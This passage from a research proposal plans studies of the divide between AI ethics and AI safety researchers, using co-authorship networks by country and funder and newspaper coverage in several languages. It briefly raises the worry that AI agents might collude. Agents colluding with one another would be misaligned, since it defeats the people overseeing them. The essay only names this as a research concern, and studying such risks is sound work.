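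Agents could still give the camps a reason to work together. After a break-in, people who can study an agent's behaviour are needed to find out what happened, and people who understand liability are needed to decide who should pay for the damage. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers from before the incidents that connected the two fields on the risks of many AI systems acting at once. Yet both fields have reason to study these risks, since a safety researcher may worry that agents will collude and an ethics researcher may worry that agents built from the same parts will share a fault. A rise in joint papers after 2026 would be better evidence of a change than statements to the press.

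Australia deserves particular attention because it had both camps but no visible quarrel between them before a local event involved one of its government's systems. If Australians now begin to argue about whether to call the problem ethics or safety, that event will have started a dispute that years of English-language newspapers apparently did not.

### Co-authors by country and funder

Two studies would help to separate the causes, and a small team could carry out either.

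One way to test these explanations would be to add countries and funders to Roytburg and Miller's data on co-authors, which they have promised to release once their paper is accepted. Many papers name their funder in the acknowledgements, and researchers could check those names against the grant lists that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have published. The data should also start earlier than 2020. A 2012 start would cover the years before Musk's gift and the fairness conferences.

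The team first needs to correct the authors' labels, because joint papers make co-authors look alike. It could label each co-author using only the papers they wrote without the other. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher wrote a paper together, their separate work would still place them in different camps, and their collaboration would count as a link between the two.

The team would then compare how often ties cross between the camps in different countries, and among people in the same country with different funders. It should publish the results with and without an adjustment for funding, for the reasons shown by the forum example. It could also follow individuals over time. If a researcher stops writing with the other camp after a safety donor begins to fund her, and starts again when the grant ends, her education and politics are unlikely to be the reason.

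Sample size would be a problem outside the largest countries. Suppose 17% of ties cross between the camps in one group and 12% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the team would need about 770 ties in each group, and more in practice because one prolific author can account for dozens of them. Germany, France and Canada may have enough, but Estonia and Ireland surely don't. Acknowledgements also leave out some funders, and AI company staff often have no grants to acknowledge, so the study would have to record employers as well.

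### One set of questions for newspapers in several languages

Co-authorship can't measure hostility between the two fields, and neither can most research papers, because researchers mostly quarrel elsewhere. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort 3,536 papers by how they dealt with the other field. It placed 95.4% under disengagement and 32 papers, less than 1%, under radical confrontation. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but both shares were tiny.

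The other study would therefore look at newspapers, using the same questions in every language. It could compare English-language papers from the United States, Britain, Ireland and Australia with papers in German, French and Dutch. Two periods would be enough to begin with, spring 2023 and summer and autumn 2026. The team should draw articles at random from paid archives, so that paywalls don't exclude the longest ones.

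For each article, readers would answer a few questions:

- Does it mention a present harm of AI, a catastrophic risk, or both?
- Does it quote or name a member of either camp?
- Does anyone in it criticise the other camp, and is the target a person, a field or a company?
- Is it a translation, or does it report a dispute from another country?
- Did a donor with an interest in AI pay for it?

The most useful figure would be the share of articles that set the two camps against each other, among those that mention both kinds of danger. If the English-language press caused the hostility, that share should be clearly higher in all four English-speaking countries than in the others. If it were high in Irish papers only in reports about Californians, those papers would be repeating a quarrel from California. A similar share in every language would be evidence against blaming the English-language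 press, but not against the influence of English itself.

The readers should work in the original language, since a translation may soften or sharpen an insult. Some bilingual readers would have to answer the questions for articles in two languages, to check that "criticise" means the same thing in both. All the readers should answer independently. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked their language model, their agreement with it was initially modest, at 0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own answers, so the higher figures partly measure how persuasive those reasons were.

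This plan would need at least seven countries, counting one each for German, French and Dutch. Taking 300 articles from each gives 2,100. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 350 hours, or about 420 if a second person also reads a fifth of them.
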